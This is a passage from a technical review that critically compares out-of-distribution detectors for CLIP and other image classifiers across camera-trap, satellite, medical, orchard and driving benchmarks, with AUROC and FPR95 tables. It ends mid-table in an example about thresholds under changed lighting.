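The agreement also doesn't extend to field data. Applying the same formula to the table gives a correlation of −0.43 between ImageNet-X and iWildCam, and −0.25 between iWildCam and FMoW. With only nine detectors, neither value differs reliably from zero. The detector with the best score on ImageNet-X was the worst of the nine on iWildCam's camera-trap images.

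Noda and colleagues also conclude that few-shot detectors lose more than zero-shot ones, because training on a few pictures makes a detector rely on the style of those pictures. The averages give little support for this. The four few-shot detectors lose 5.9 points on average, compared with 5.3 for the five zero-shot ones, and CLIPN, a zero-shot detector, loses the most.

The matched pairs are better evidence. CoOp loses 7.2 points compared with 5.5 for MCM, and LoCoOp loses 5.3 compared with 4.6 for GL-MCM. The breakdown by source shows a similar pattern. CoOp and NegPrompt drop noticeably from ImageNet-V2's photographs to ImageNet-R's drawings and toys, while zero-shot detectors show a smaller gap. Learned prompts are probably somewhat biased towards ordinary photographs, but that bias accounts for only a point or two of the loss here.

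### Does CLIP know the animals?

Wilds-FS-X introduces real-world shift through new cameras and newer satellite pictures. The classification accuracy that Noda and colleagues report on the known classes suggests that something other than this shift causes the low scores on the benchmark.

| Method | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, familiar years | FMoW, new years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
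| Zero-shot CLIP | 7.6% | 14.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
| CoOp | 40.8% | 41.4% | 38.0% | 39.5% |
| LoCoOp | 45.4% | 43.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% |
| NegPrompt | 36.2% | 37.5% | 35.6% | 37.9% |
| IDPrompt | 9.3% | 12.4% | 24.9% | 27.6% |

Zero-shot CLIP misclassifies at least three in four pictures on both iWildCam and FMoW, in familiar and new domains alike. This is still better than guessing, which would be right about 1% of the time on iWildCam's 91 known animals and 3% on FMoW's 31 known types of site. A detector that relies on the match between a picture and its class name gets little useful information if CLIP can't connect the two.

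Cao and colleagues hid half the classes in four collections without adding any change of camera, place or year, which makes their results a useful comparison. The table gives AUROC for MCM, EOE with generated labels, and EOE with the real names of the unknown classes.

| Collection | MCM | EOE, generated labels | EOE, real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.5% | 73.4% | 81.4% |
| Cars | 68.7% | 71.6% | 83.7% |
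| Pets | 84.9% | 90.3% | 95.6% |
| Food | 91.8% | 92.0% | 97.8% |

MCM does worse on these birds than on iWildCam, although the conditions have not changed. Even with the real names, the score on birds is only 81%, and much of the remaining error presumably comes from CLIP confusing similar species. Low AUROC on Wilds-FS-X could therefore occur without any covariate shift.

Poor knowledge of the classes can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP is less accurate on iWildCam than on FMoW, yet MCM's AUROC is 24 points higher on iWildCam. The empty frames among iWildCam's unknown pictures probably account for much of the difference, because FMoW has no equivalent. NegLabel is well suited to rejecting empty frames, since it compares a picture's similarity to the whole list of known animals with its similarity to unrelated words, regardless of which known animal is present. Its first place on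 iWildCam is therefore weak evidence that it can detect an unlisted species.

GL-MCM scores four points below MCM on iWildCam, even though examining local regions should help it find small animals in large scenes. This may be because it takes the maximum over 196 image patches, so a rock or branch in an empty frame can raise the score by resembling a listed animal in just one patch.

### What learned prompts gain and lose in the field

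CoOp raises accuracy on iWildCam's familiar cameras from 8% to 41%, but its AUROC on the dataset is five points lower than MCM's. LoCoOp's is seven points lower than GL-MCM's. Noda and colleagues infer that extra training improves classification but makes it harder to detect subtle differences between known and unknown classes.

FMoW doesn't fit that explanation. Its classes are also hard to tell apart, yet CoOp beats MCM there by 3.6 points and LoCoOp beats GL-MCM by 3.1. A cause specific to camera traps seems more likely. The learned prompts may match the background as well as the animal, which would give empty frames from the same cameras too high a score.

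On iWildCam, the zero-shot detectors MCM, GL-MCM and NegLabel beat the few-shot detectors CoOp and LoCoOp, but two other zero-shot detectors, EOE and CLIPN, score below both. EOE may do poorly because the prompt that Noda and colleagues gave the language model steers it away from the broad groups that the listed species belong to, and most of the unlisted species belong to those same groups.

All the zero-shot detectors do better on the new cameras and newer satellite pictures than on the familiar ones. Noda and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP's pre-trained weights, but a simpler possibility is that the new sets are easier. Zero-shot CLIP didn't train on either group of cameras, and the two groups differ in content, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of the shift. Unknown pictures make up 53% of the test images from familiar cameras and 66% of those from new ones. If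 the extra ones are mostly empty frames, they would raise AUROC.

The zero-shot results can still measure how hard each set is. CoOp, LoCoOp and IDPrompt have a higher AUROC on iWildCam's familiar cameras, whereas zero-shot AUROC is higher on the new ones. CoOp also improves accuracy over zero-shot CLIP by 33 points on familiar cameras, compared with 27 on new ones. This is stronger evidence than anything in ImageNet-FS-X that learned prompts depend on the training conditions, because the shift is real and the comparison accounts for the difference in difficulty.

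### Why another study found CLIP resilient to noise

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, reach a more favourable conclusion about image quality. They tested a detector that resembles MCM but adds as many out-of-distribution prompts as there are known classes to the denominator:

S(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / (Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ/τ))

AUROC stayed nearly level as most of the tested types of noise and blur grew stronger, but it fell more noticeably with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

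The tests differ in which images change and in how close the unknown classes are to the known ones. The experiments where Jiang and colleagues shifted the known images fall between the other two.

| Study | Shifted pictures | Unknown classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Both sides, one strength at a time | Plants, scenes, textures | AUROC nearly level for most corruptions |
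| Jiang and colleagues | Known side only | Plants, scenes, textures | MCM falls from 91% to between 72% and 87%; NegLabel stays between 88% and 95% |
| Noda and colleagues, ImageNet-FS-X | Both sides, mixed with ordinary pictures | Siblings of the known classes | All nine lose 4 to 7 points |

When every picture gets the same noise, AUROC can hide a drop in the scores. For example, if a known picture scores 0.8 and an unknown one 0.6, and noise lowers both by 0.3, the known picture still scores higher, so AUROC is 100% on both the clean pair and the noisy pair. When all four pictures are pooled, AUROC falls to 75%, because the noisy known picture, at 0.5, scores below the clean unknown one, at 0.6. A camera trap produces good and bad pictures and usually applies one threshold to all of them, so the pooled figure is closer to how it is used.

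Pooling doesn't explain everything, because Noda and colleagues also found much lower AUROC on ImageNet-C when they scored it separately. The similarity of the classes must matter there. Moderate noise leaves a dog looking quite unlike an orchid, but it may well hide the markings that distinguish one dog breed from another.

Jiang and colleagues' results also show how much the choice of unknown classes matters. With ImageNet-R as the known images, NegLabel had an AUROC of 95% against plants, scenes and textures, compared with 77% for MCM. Jiang and colleagues describe this as remarkable robustness, and NegLabel's small loss on ImageNet-FS-X is consistent with that. But when the unknown classes are siblings, NegLabel has a slightly lower AUROC than MCM both before and after the shift, and a detector that loses little under a shift can still miss most of the unknown classes that matter.

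### Sensitivity to wording

Lee and colleagues found that the same kind of detector was far more sensitive to the wording of its prompts. They replaced words in the known-class prompts with synonyms, paraphrased them and changed the sentence structure, while keeping the out-of-distribution prompts fixed. AUROC tended to be lower when the new prompts' vectors were farther from the originals, with a correlation of about −0.42. Distance in CLIP's text space accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in AUROC, so an operator can't reliably use it to predict which rewordings will lower performance.

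They also report that these detectors are vulnerable to disrupted text, but the evidence is weaker. The experiment varied the length and vocabulary of the out-of-distribution prompts but did not include typing errors or deliberate attacks.

When the known classes were pet breeds, adding "pet" to the out-of-distribution prompts made detection clearly worse, and the same happened with food, birds and dogs. A known Siamese cat matches "pet" well, which lowers its score. For the same reason, "animal" and "mammal" would be poor negative labels for a detector of the Big Five.

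The effects of noise and wording can't be compared directly, because there is no common scale for the size of a blur and a paraphrase. Sensitivity to wording still matters for Wilds-FS-X, since a prompt can use a species' common or Latin name, and can describe a satellite picture as "a photo of an airport" or "an airport seen from above". A wording that was rare in CLIP's training captions could lower both accuracy and AUROC even if the camera and year stayed the same. Testing ten wordings with a zero-shot detector would need no training or new pictures.

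## Have newer detectors closed the gap?

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 are meant to keep working when image conditions change. They adjust how they score a photograph, whereas Lens takes another one when the exposure is poor. Some of the reported scores are very high, but nearly all come from tests on digital corruptions or changes of style, and the most successful detector needs conditions that a camera trap rarely offers.

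### A reference point that moves with the images

MSP, ViM and MCM apply the same rule to every image. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DART, a detector that adjusts its rule as images arrive in batches. It needs no labels or training images and leaves the classifier unchanged. DART keeps two running averages of image features, one for images it has accepted and one for images it has rejected. The line between the averages gives the direction in which the two groups differ. If fog or sensor noise changes every new image, both averages move, and the line moves with them.

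Write a for the accepted average, r for the rejected average and z for a new image's features. The score is

S_DART(x) = 1 − ‖z − a‖ / (‖z − a‖ + ‖z − r‖)

An image halfway between the averages scores 0.5. If a leopard's features lie 4 units from a and 6 from r, it scores 0.6. A cheetah whose features lie 6 units from a and 4 from r scores 0.4.

For each batch, DART

1. scores the images using the averages from the previous batch;
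2. splits them into two groups at the threshold that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible;
3. drops images unusually far from their group's average, and averages the features of the rest to get â and r̂;
4. moves each running average a fifth of the way towards the new one, so that a becomes 0.8a + 0.2â.

The first batch has no earlier averages, so DART splits it by MSP. DART repeats the procedure at several layers and averages the scores, because different shifts damage different layers. In one test, noise made known and unknown images harder to tell apart in the late layers, while defocus did so in the early layers.

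If the first split is poor, a can end up among the unknown images and r among the known ones. DART would then keep accepting the wrong group, and each new batch would reinforce the mistake. To catch this, it computes m, the average features of the images that MSP would accept, in every tenth batch. It swaps a and r if both of these hold:

‖a − m‖ > 2‖r − m‖ and cos(a, m) < cos(r, m)

The correction raised average AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7% on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100's very small images. It works only while MSP still tends to give known images higher scores than unknown ones.

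### Fifteen corruptions on both sides

For the main test, Lee and colleagues used ImageNet as the known classes and took unknown images from ImageNet-O, Places, SUN, iNaturalist and Textures. They applied the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, at full strength, to known and unknown images alike. Each batch had 100 known and 100 unknown images, with one corruption and one unknown collection. These are the average AUROCs for a large convolutional network:

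| Detector | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| KNN | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length one | 90.5% | 62.0% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

ViM's 30.3% on corrupted images is worse than guessing, because a random unknown image scores higher than a random known one about 70% of the time. Reversing the score's sign would give 70% on these images but only 12% on clean ones, so an operator would have to know when to reverse it.

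ViM, KNN and Mahalanobis compare an image with stored information about clean training images. Corruption moves known images away from that reference, so these detectors score them as unfamiliar. MSP uses no stored reference. It measures only how strongly the classifier favors one class over the others, which remains somewhat informative on a noisy photograph.

A fixed reference explains why these detectors get worse, but not why they fall below 50%, since the corruption moves the unknown images too. For that to happen, the known images must end up looking less familiar than the unknown ones. Short feature vectors may be part of the reason, and they probably also led ViM to accept nearly blank camera captures. Scaling the vectors to a common length raised Mahalanobis's score from 26% to 62% here, and from 22% to 76% with a ResNet-50. But KNN also used scaled vectors and still scored 37.8%,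 so length can't be the only cause.

The collapse also depends on the network and the data. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with a small network trained on altered images, ViM scored 62.9% and MSP 61.6%. OODD compares image features with a fixed sample of training features and a growing store of suspected unknown features. It scored 83.6% in the same test, and DART scored 77.7%.

DART's lead over ODIN is also less secure than it appears in the table. With a ResNet-50, DART scored 87.4% on corrupted images and ODIN 86.5%, although DART's FPR95 was much lower (20% against 38%). ODIN scored only 73% on clean images with the same network, so it is probably reacting in part to traces of the corruption, which may not carry over to real photographs.

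With CLIP, the pattern is similar:

| Detector | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 96.4% | 81.4% |
| GL-MCM | 93.8% | 82.9% |
| LoCoOp | 97.1% | 84.2% |
| AdaNeg | 95.6% | 77.1% |
| DART | 99.7% | 96.3% |

MCM's FPR95 rose from 14% to 63%, and DART's from 1% to 9%. The absolute figures need some caution, because Ming and colleagues reported 91% for MCM on clean images with a CLIP model of about this size and unknown collections that were the same except for ImageNet-O.

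AdaNeg extends NegLabel by updating its negative labels as unknown images arrive. Its performance dropped more than MCM's did, so adapting to incoming images is not enough by itself. AdaNeg updates only its representation of what is unknown, while DART also updates its representation of what is known, which may explain the difference between them.

### What DART needs from the stream

DART can find a useful line only if each batch contains enough of both groups. With a ResNet-50 and iNaturalist plants as the unknown images, AUROC depended on the share of plants in each batch:

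| Unknown share | Normal start | After five balanced batches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5% | – |
| 20% | 93.9% | – |
| 10% | 70.3% | 96.2% |
| 5% | – | 95.3% |
| 1% | – | 89.2% |

For the last column, DART began with five batches of 200 images, each containing 100 unknowns, and then updated its averages more slowly. If 1% of a camera trap's pictures show unlisted species, the ranger would have to go through about 50,000 pictures to find those 500 unknown images, and would have to recognise them without the detector's help.

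DART also works well only when the unknown images resemble each other. It scored between 91% and 95% with two unknown collections mixed in each batch, but fell to 68.1% with all five, probably because a single average can't represent orchids, kitchens and woven cloth at once. MSP averaged 84% on the same five collections one at a time. Because it scores each image separately, mixing them in equal parts would leave it at about 84%, well ahead of DART. Lee and colleagues consider such extreme mixtures rare, because a camera's surroundings limit what it can photograph. But a savanna camera will still record dozens of unlisted species and many empty frames, and whether these form one group or several is an open question.

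Using one collection at a time creates a further problem, because DART can learn what distinguishes that collection from ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, it scored 99.3% on corrupted pictures from Places. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found a known ImageNet class in about 60% of the Places images they checked, and a detector that scored those images like other known images could reach only about 70%. DART must therefore be separating scenes from pictures of objects, whether or not the scene contains a known object.

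ImageNet-O is a better test of recognising classes because its pictures come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's. On its corrupted images, DART scored 66.6% with the large network and 58.8% with the ResNet-50. Mahalanobis with scaled features reached 77.5% with the ResNet-50.

DART can fail completely when known and unknown images differ in quality. When the known images were corrupted at full strength and the unknown ones only mildly, its AUROC was 0.3%, meaning it almost perfectly reversed the two groups. The heavy corruption had probably lowered MSP on the known images so far that the check for swapped averages didn't work. A camera could easily record known leopards in grainy infrared and unknown cheetahs in colour, because leopards are active mostly at night and cheetahs mostly by day, though Lee and colleagues think such a split is unlikely when both groups share an environment.

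DART does cope with some harder streams. It stayed above 90% when known and unknown images had different types of corruption at full strength, and it scored 92.7% with all 15 corruptions mixed in each batch, though ODIN reached 92.2% in that test. DART also needs little storage. With a ResNet-50, it stores 0.04 megabytes, compared with about 10 gigabytes for KNN, so it would fit easily on a device in the field.

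### Adding knowledge of the classes

A CLIP-based detector can also do badly in ordinary light when a task's pictures or class names are unlike the captioned images CLIP was trained on, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call "zero-shot shift". The term fits the satellite pictures in Wilds-FS-X, where CLIP classified only about one site in five correctly.

Their detector, COOkeD, averages the class probabilities of three classifiers:

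p(x) = (p_trained(x) + p_probe(x) + p_zero-shot(x)) / 3

COOkeD averages the class probabilities from three classifiers: an ordinary classifier trained on labelled pictures, a probe consisting of a single layer trained on CLIP's image features, and CLIP with class names. It then measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the classes, and treats an even spread as a sign of an unknown class. If the three classifiers give confident but different answers, the average is also spread out, so their disagreement lowers the score.

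COOkeD's gain is large where CLIP is weak. On satellite pictures with half the classes hidden, COOkeD had an AUROC of 93%, compared with 72% for MCM and 66% for NegLabel. On surface textures with hidden classes, the figures were 79%, 62% and 55%. Much of this gain comes from the labelled pictures rather than from combining models. In a comparison with a smaller trained classifier, the probe alone scored 96% on the satellite pictures and the full combination 94%. Neither the satellite test nor the texture test changed the place, season or sensor.

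Under changed conditions, COOkeD helps classification more than detection. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test on ImageNet, COOkeD with a large CLIP model raised accuracy from 54% to 74%. Its average detection AUROC was 75.4%, lower than the 76.8% reached by SCALE, which rescales a ResNet-50's late activations and uses no CLIP model.

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that builds its own list of known classes from unlabelled pictures of those classes. It sorts the pictures into 4,000 clusters by their CLIP features and matches each picture to the closest of about 79,000 WordNet nouns and adjectives. The most common word in a cluster becomes the cluster's name. Words that name no cluster become negative labels, and the detector then scores images much as NegLabel does.

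Using a very large CLIP model, ClusterMine averaged 94.6% across six collections of unknown images when the known images were ordinary ImageNet pictures, and 88.9% when they came from ImageNet-C. The unknown images stayed clean, which makes this test harder than one that applies the same corruption to both sets. NegLabel, with more negative labels than usual, fell from 92.3% to 86.3%. Both methods lost about six points, so ClusterMine's lead on corrupted images comes mainly from its higher score on ordinary ones. On drawings and other renditions, NegLabel scored slightly higher, with 91.7% against ClusterMine's 90.8%.

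With a smaller CLIP model, ClusterMine scored 80% to AdaNeg's 77% on lookalike classes, but 90% to AdaNeg's 96% on easier ones. Camera-trap pictures could be harder for it because pictures from one camera share a background. ClusterMine might group them by location rather than species and choose words that describe the vegetation.

### Rescoring the best match

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, keep CLIP's class names but change the score. Their detector sets an image's highest similarity to zero and measures how much this changes the Energy. If s₁ is the highest similarity, the change is

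log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) − log(1 + Σⱼ≥₂ exp(sⱼ/τ))

A known image should depend heavily on its best match and so show a large change. At the temperature Zhu and colleagues use, τ = 0.01, the 1 in the second term is negligible, and the formula reduces to −log(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the softmax probability of the best match. This ranks images exactly as p₁ does, which makes it MSP in another form. The version they tested does the same for the second-best match and averages the two results:

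△Energy(x) ≈ −½ [log(1 − p₁) + log(1 − p₂)]

It therefore penalises an image less if two class names share most of the probability, as "leopard" and "lion" might for an infrared leopard.

Zhu and colleagues treated 40% of the ImageNet classes as known and the rest as unknown. The shifted known images were renditions, sketches, newly collected photographs and photographs that an earlier classifier had misclassified. △Energy had an AUROC of 78.7% on them, compared with 78.6% for MSP, 75.7% for MCM and 67.4% for NegLabel. The near tie with MSP follows from the formula if the MSP baseline used CLIP's usual temperature.

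The paper also proves that △Energy accepts no more unknown images than MCM when the highest similarity is at most τ ln 2. With τ = 0.01, that limit is 0.007, while CLIP's best matches are typically above 0.2, so the proof does not cover the setting in the experiments. A version of △Energy with prompts learned from 16 images per class did better than CoOp with MCM, at 81.9% against 72.9%.

### Drift from one period to the next

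T-QPM, from Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, is the only one of these detectors with tests on changes that cameras recorded over time. It requires a caption for every picture and combines four comparisons:

S(x, t) = S_image,names + β S_image,period − γ S_caption,names − η S_caption,period

The first and third terms compare the picture and its caption with the known class names. The other two compare them with typical CLIP outputs for known pictures from period t. T-QPM learns only the weights β and η, but it needs new labelled pictures in every period. The minus signs are odd because the caption "a leopard by the river" would lower a leopard's score. Naiknaware and Sekeh reason that a caption close to a known class can expose an unknown picture whose appearance doesn't fit it.

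The tests use CLEAR100, which sorts photographs into ten successive periods, and CORe50, whose recording sessions differ in background and lighting. With captioned web pictures from COCO as the unknown images, these were the AUROCs:

| Known images | Detector | Second period or session | Eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR100 | MCM | 92.8% | 90.4% |
| CLEAR100 | T-QPM | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| CORe50 | MCM | 92.3% | 90.1% |
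| CORe50 | T-QPM | 98.9% | 97.6% |

T-QPM loses little performance, but these results are hard to interpret. The known and unknown images come from different collections, so differences in style, and possibly in caption wording, could help separate them. The MCM figures are also suspiciously regular. On CLEAR100, MCM's FPR95 rises by exactly 8.2 points between the two periods for each of the five unknown collections, and switching to a smaller CLIP model adds exactly 2.0 points in every case. Separate measurements would rarely be so uniform, so the comparison needs repeating. T-QPM also relies on captions, which camera traps don't provide.

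### When unknown images match the class names too well

A paper from October 2026 offers a partial explanation for such failures. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, study a detector that uses only the similarity between an image and its best-matching class name. Let m be the average best match for known images and u the average for unknown ones. The quantity that matters is the gap

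γ = m − u

Sekeh and Wisell call unknown images "soft" if the gap is large and "hard" if it is small. They prove that if images from two environments have similar CLIP embeddings, and the known images match their class names well, images from each environment are hard for a detector built for the other to reject. Cheetah images, for example, are hard for a Big Five detector.

A change of conditions can also push AUROC below 50% by making the gap negative. Suppose the best match averages 0.27 for leopards and 0.24 for cheetahs, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the values are normally distributed, AUROC is about 86%. If infrared lowers both averages by 0.05, the gap and the AUROC stay the same. But if the leopards appear in infrared and the cheetahs in daylight, the gap becomes 0.22 − 0.24 = −0.02, and AUROC falls to about 24%.

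The proved guarantees are much weaker than this example. With ν for the sum of the two variances, a positive gap guarantees only that

AUROC ≥ γ² / (γ² + ν)

For the daylight animals, that is 53%. The theory describes one kind of score and can't explain the results for ViM, which uses no class names. It also covers environments with different class lists rather than the same species under new light, and its main argument is presented without experiments.

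Sekeh and Wisell show that adding class names to a single list without changing the threshold can never reduce the number of unknown images a detector accepts, because the best match score can only rise or stay the same. A ranger network that pooled its parks' species lists would therefore have to raise the threshold. They suggest weighting the names from other environments instead. They prove that this weighting accepts no more unknown images than MCM does at an adjusted threshold, but the proof doesn't show that it would do better when both methods accept 95% of known images.

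### No tests on camera captures or WILDS

None of the five new detectors has main results on ImageNet-ES, its successors or any WILDS dataset.

| Detector | How the known images changed in the main tests |
|---|---|
| DART | Digital corruptions |
| COOkeD | Digital corruptions, renditions, newly collected photographs |
| ClusterMine | Digital corruptions, renditions, sketches, newly collected and unusually hard photographs |
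| △Energy | Renditions, sketches, paintings, cartoons, photographs from other collections |
| T-QPM | Later periods, new sessions, blur and JPEG compression |

The only shifts in DART's tests are digital corruptions. The tests of COOkeD, ClusterMine and △Energy add changes of style and some new photographs, but nobody deliberately varied the light or camera settings for those photographs. Only T-QPM's tests include recorded changes in lighting. DART's reliance on digital corruption is a little surprising, because Hyung-Sin Kim worked on both DART and ImageNet-ES, and the DART paper cites ImageNet-ES.

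There is therefore no proof that DART's two averages would stay distinct when a bad exposure has destroyed detail, or that unlisted animals at a new camera form a group DART can track. COOkeD's probe learns from labelled pictures, as CoOp does, and CoOp was worse than zero-shot MCM at rejecting unknown classes on iWildCam. COOkeD's zero-shot member might offset any similar loss at a new camera, but its published results can't show whether it would.

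## What can these benchmarks not establish?

Testing DART or COOkeD on ImageNet-ES and iWildCam would show only how they perform on photographed screens and camera-trap images. A hospital or a carmaker would still have to guess whether the results apply to its own images. Operators in any field would also need to know how many false alarms to expect, whether CLIP's training data already included the "unknown" classes, and whether scores from a 2021 model are a good guide to a newer model's performance.

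### Hospitals, orchards and roads

Ju, Zhou and colleagues, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), tested CLIP-style models on three kinds of medical image.

| Field | Known classes | Unknown classes | Known classes, changed imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | Normal, diabetic retinopathy | Macular degeneration, glaucoma | Ultra-wide-field photographs |
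| Chest X-rays | Normal, pneumonia | COVID-19 pneumonia | CT scans |
| Lung tissue | Benign, adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Colon tissue |

Each field has 300 known images, 300 unknown images, and between 204 and 300 images with changed imaging. Another 300 ordinary photographs come from ImageNet. Ju and colleagues call the test full-spectrum but count the images with changed imaging as OOD. Under Yang, Zhou and Liu's full-spectrum rule, the detector should accept those images.

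These are the AUROCs for MCM and for CoOp, which learned its prompts from 50 images per class. Each field has its own model, trained on medical images and text.

| Field and model | Unknown classes: MCM | CoOp | Changed imaging: MCM | CoOp | ImageNet photographs: MCM | CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, FLAIR | 53.9% | 70.3% | 42.4% | 45.6% | 76.4% | 90.4% |
| Chest, UniMedCLIP | 53.7% | 76.4% | 75.9% | 83.5% | 62.9% | 56.2% |
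| Tissue, QuiltNet | 55.9% | 67.2% | 39.8% | 55.6% | 51.9% | 66.4% |

MCM barely beats chance on unknown diseases, much as it did on FMoW's satellite images. With 300 images on each side, an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so 54% could easily be luck. On FMoW, a likely cause was that CLIP could hardly classify the known classes. That can't explain the result on the eye photographs, because FLAIR separated the two known classes with an AUROC of 94%. A model can therefore separate its known classes well and still fail to detect a disease outside them.

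Learned prompts improved detection of unknown diseases in all three fields, by 11 to 23 points. On iWildCam, they had lowered CoOp's score by five points. The medical result makes it less likely that few-shot training harms detection in general, and more likely that something about camera traps, such as the repeated backgrounds, caused the drop on iWildCam.

Unrelated images are easy to detect in ImageNet benchmarks, but medical models were surprisingly poor at separating ordinary photographs from medical images. A general CLIP model did much better, separating ImageNet photographs from medical images almost perfectly, even though it sorted eye photographs into their known classes at about chance level. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models put all natural images into a single medical class with high confidence. They also tried more detailed prompts, written by a chat model,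 that describe what a disease looks like. These prompts raised MCM's AUROC from 42% to 88% for FLAIR on changed imaging, but lowered it from 63% to 35% for UniMedCLIP on ImageNet photographs.

Replacing an X-ray with a CT scan changes the image far more than using a new scanner or a different tissue stain. A detector's performance on the medical benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the kind of shift in Camelyon17, which hospitals probably encounter more often.

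An orchard classifier had similar trouble with unrelated pictures. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a ResNet-18 to sort 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. It reached a balanced accuracy of 93%. Shah then showed it cars, surface textures and flowers, with these AUROCs:

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
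| Energy, no retraining | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy, retrained | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra "unknown" class | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The last three methods also trained on 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O as examples of unknown inputs. Outlier exposure teaches the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes on such pictures. Retraining with Energy widens the gap between the energies of leaves and those of other pictures.

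When apple leaves are the known classes, maximum softmax probability (MSP) scores a random flower higher than a random leaf more than half the time, and a threshold that accepts 95% of leaves also accepts every car. On OpenOOD's far group, with ImageNet as the known classes, MSP scored a random known image higher than a random unknown one 85% of the time. A classifier trained for a narrow task may not have learned features that distinguish leaves from cars, because the task may not have required them.

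Shah leaves the extra class out of the comparison and treats it as a rough upper limit because it was trained on labelled unknown images. This exclusion is hard to justify, since outlier exposure and the retrained Energy score used the same 1,600 pictures. The near-perfect result suggests that a network can easily separate leaves from everything else once it has a few examples of everything else. It is much harder to say whether any of these methods would notice an unlisted leaf disease. Shah could have tested this more closely with the rare classes and the leaves with several labels, but removed them. The training and test pictures also come from a random split of one collection, so the experiment includes no deliberate change of season, orchard or light.

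Driving studies do cover weather and darkness. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested the street-scene monitor described earlier with features from several models. The monitor flags pictures whose features have low density. In the results below, that density is computed with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps the features to a bell curve, where density is easy to compute. All shifted pictures count as OOD, and the table gives FPR95.

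| Test pictures | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Grounding DINO, Swin-B | DINOv2 ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects lying on the road | 34% | 16% | 54% |
| Rain added by software | 12% | 0% | 37% |
| Real rain | 25% | 35% | 67% |
| Real fog | 7% | 8% | 59% |
| Real night | 16% | 2% | 39% |
| Real snow | 5% | 4% | 38% |

Grounding DINO, a model built to find objects from text descriptions, flagged every image with synthetic rain but missed 35% of those with real rain. Keser and colleagues point out that the software simulates drops on the lens, while the real images show only wet streets and poor visibility. The gap supports the earlier doubt about ImageNet-C, that artificial corruption is an unreliable guide to real conditions. Synthetic images can also be harder to detect than real ones. A larger CLIP model missed 67% of images with light artificial fog but only 4% of those with real fog.

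These monitors detect changed conditions much better than the confidence scores that Gokhale and colleagues tested. But they would fail a user who wants the classifier to keep working at night, because the best monitor would reject nearly every night picture. Keser and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar pictures lead to more errors. They ranked Indian street scenes by density and kept the most familiar quarter. For a network that labels each pixel, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 44% to 49%. Density therefore gives some information about errors, but the improvement is small considering that three quarters of the pictures were discarded.

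All three studies agree with the ImageNet and WILDS results that no method is best at everything. They give little reason to expect a ranking of detectors to carry over from one field to another, and a larger comparison confirms that it often doesn't. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, ran seven detectors with the same CLIP model on 17 collections of known classes. These are some of the FPR95 values:

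| Known classes | MCM | Highest similarity | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 61% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| 200 bird species | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Satellite tiles | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |
| Line drawings | 97% | 40% | 0% | 45% |

Every detector exceeded 80% on at least one collection. De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by separating two properties of CLIP's similarities between an image and the class names. The level is the highest similarity, and the sharpness is how far that similarity exceeds the average. MCM measures only sharpness, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the softmax unchanged. An image with similarities of 0.27, 0.21 and 0.18 gets the same MCM score as one with 0.17, 0.11 and 0.08, although it matches the class names far better.

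On ImageNet, sharpness is useful because a known object usually matches one of 1,000 varied names much better than the rest. A photograph of a bird matches many of the 200 bird names fairly well, so the level of the match distinguishes it from a picture of something else. Satellite tiles match none of their names sharply, so MCM has almost no signal to use.

Mahalanobis's 0% on satellite tiles is less impressive than it looks because the unknown images are ordinary photographs from the ImageNet benchmarks. A detector only has to distinguish them from images taken from above. De la Jara and colleagues call such comparisons stress tests rather than strict tests of new classes.

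### The threshold that AUROC leaves out

An operator has to choose a threshold before the new images arrive. AUROC uses no threshold, and FPR95, as De la Jara and colleagues note, conventionally takes its threshold from the known images in the test itself. Neither metric measures how well a threshold chosen on earlier images works after conditions such as lighting change.

Suppose a camera takes 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show unlisted species. The operator set the detector's threshold in familiar light to accept 95% of known animals, and at that threshold it catches 60 of the unlisted ones. When the light changes, the detector accepts only 70% of known animals.

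| | Familiar light | Changed light |
|---|---|---|
| Known animals | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 5%, or 495 | 30%, or 2,970 |
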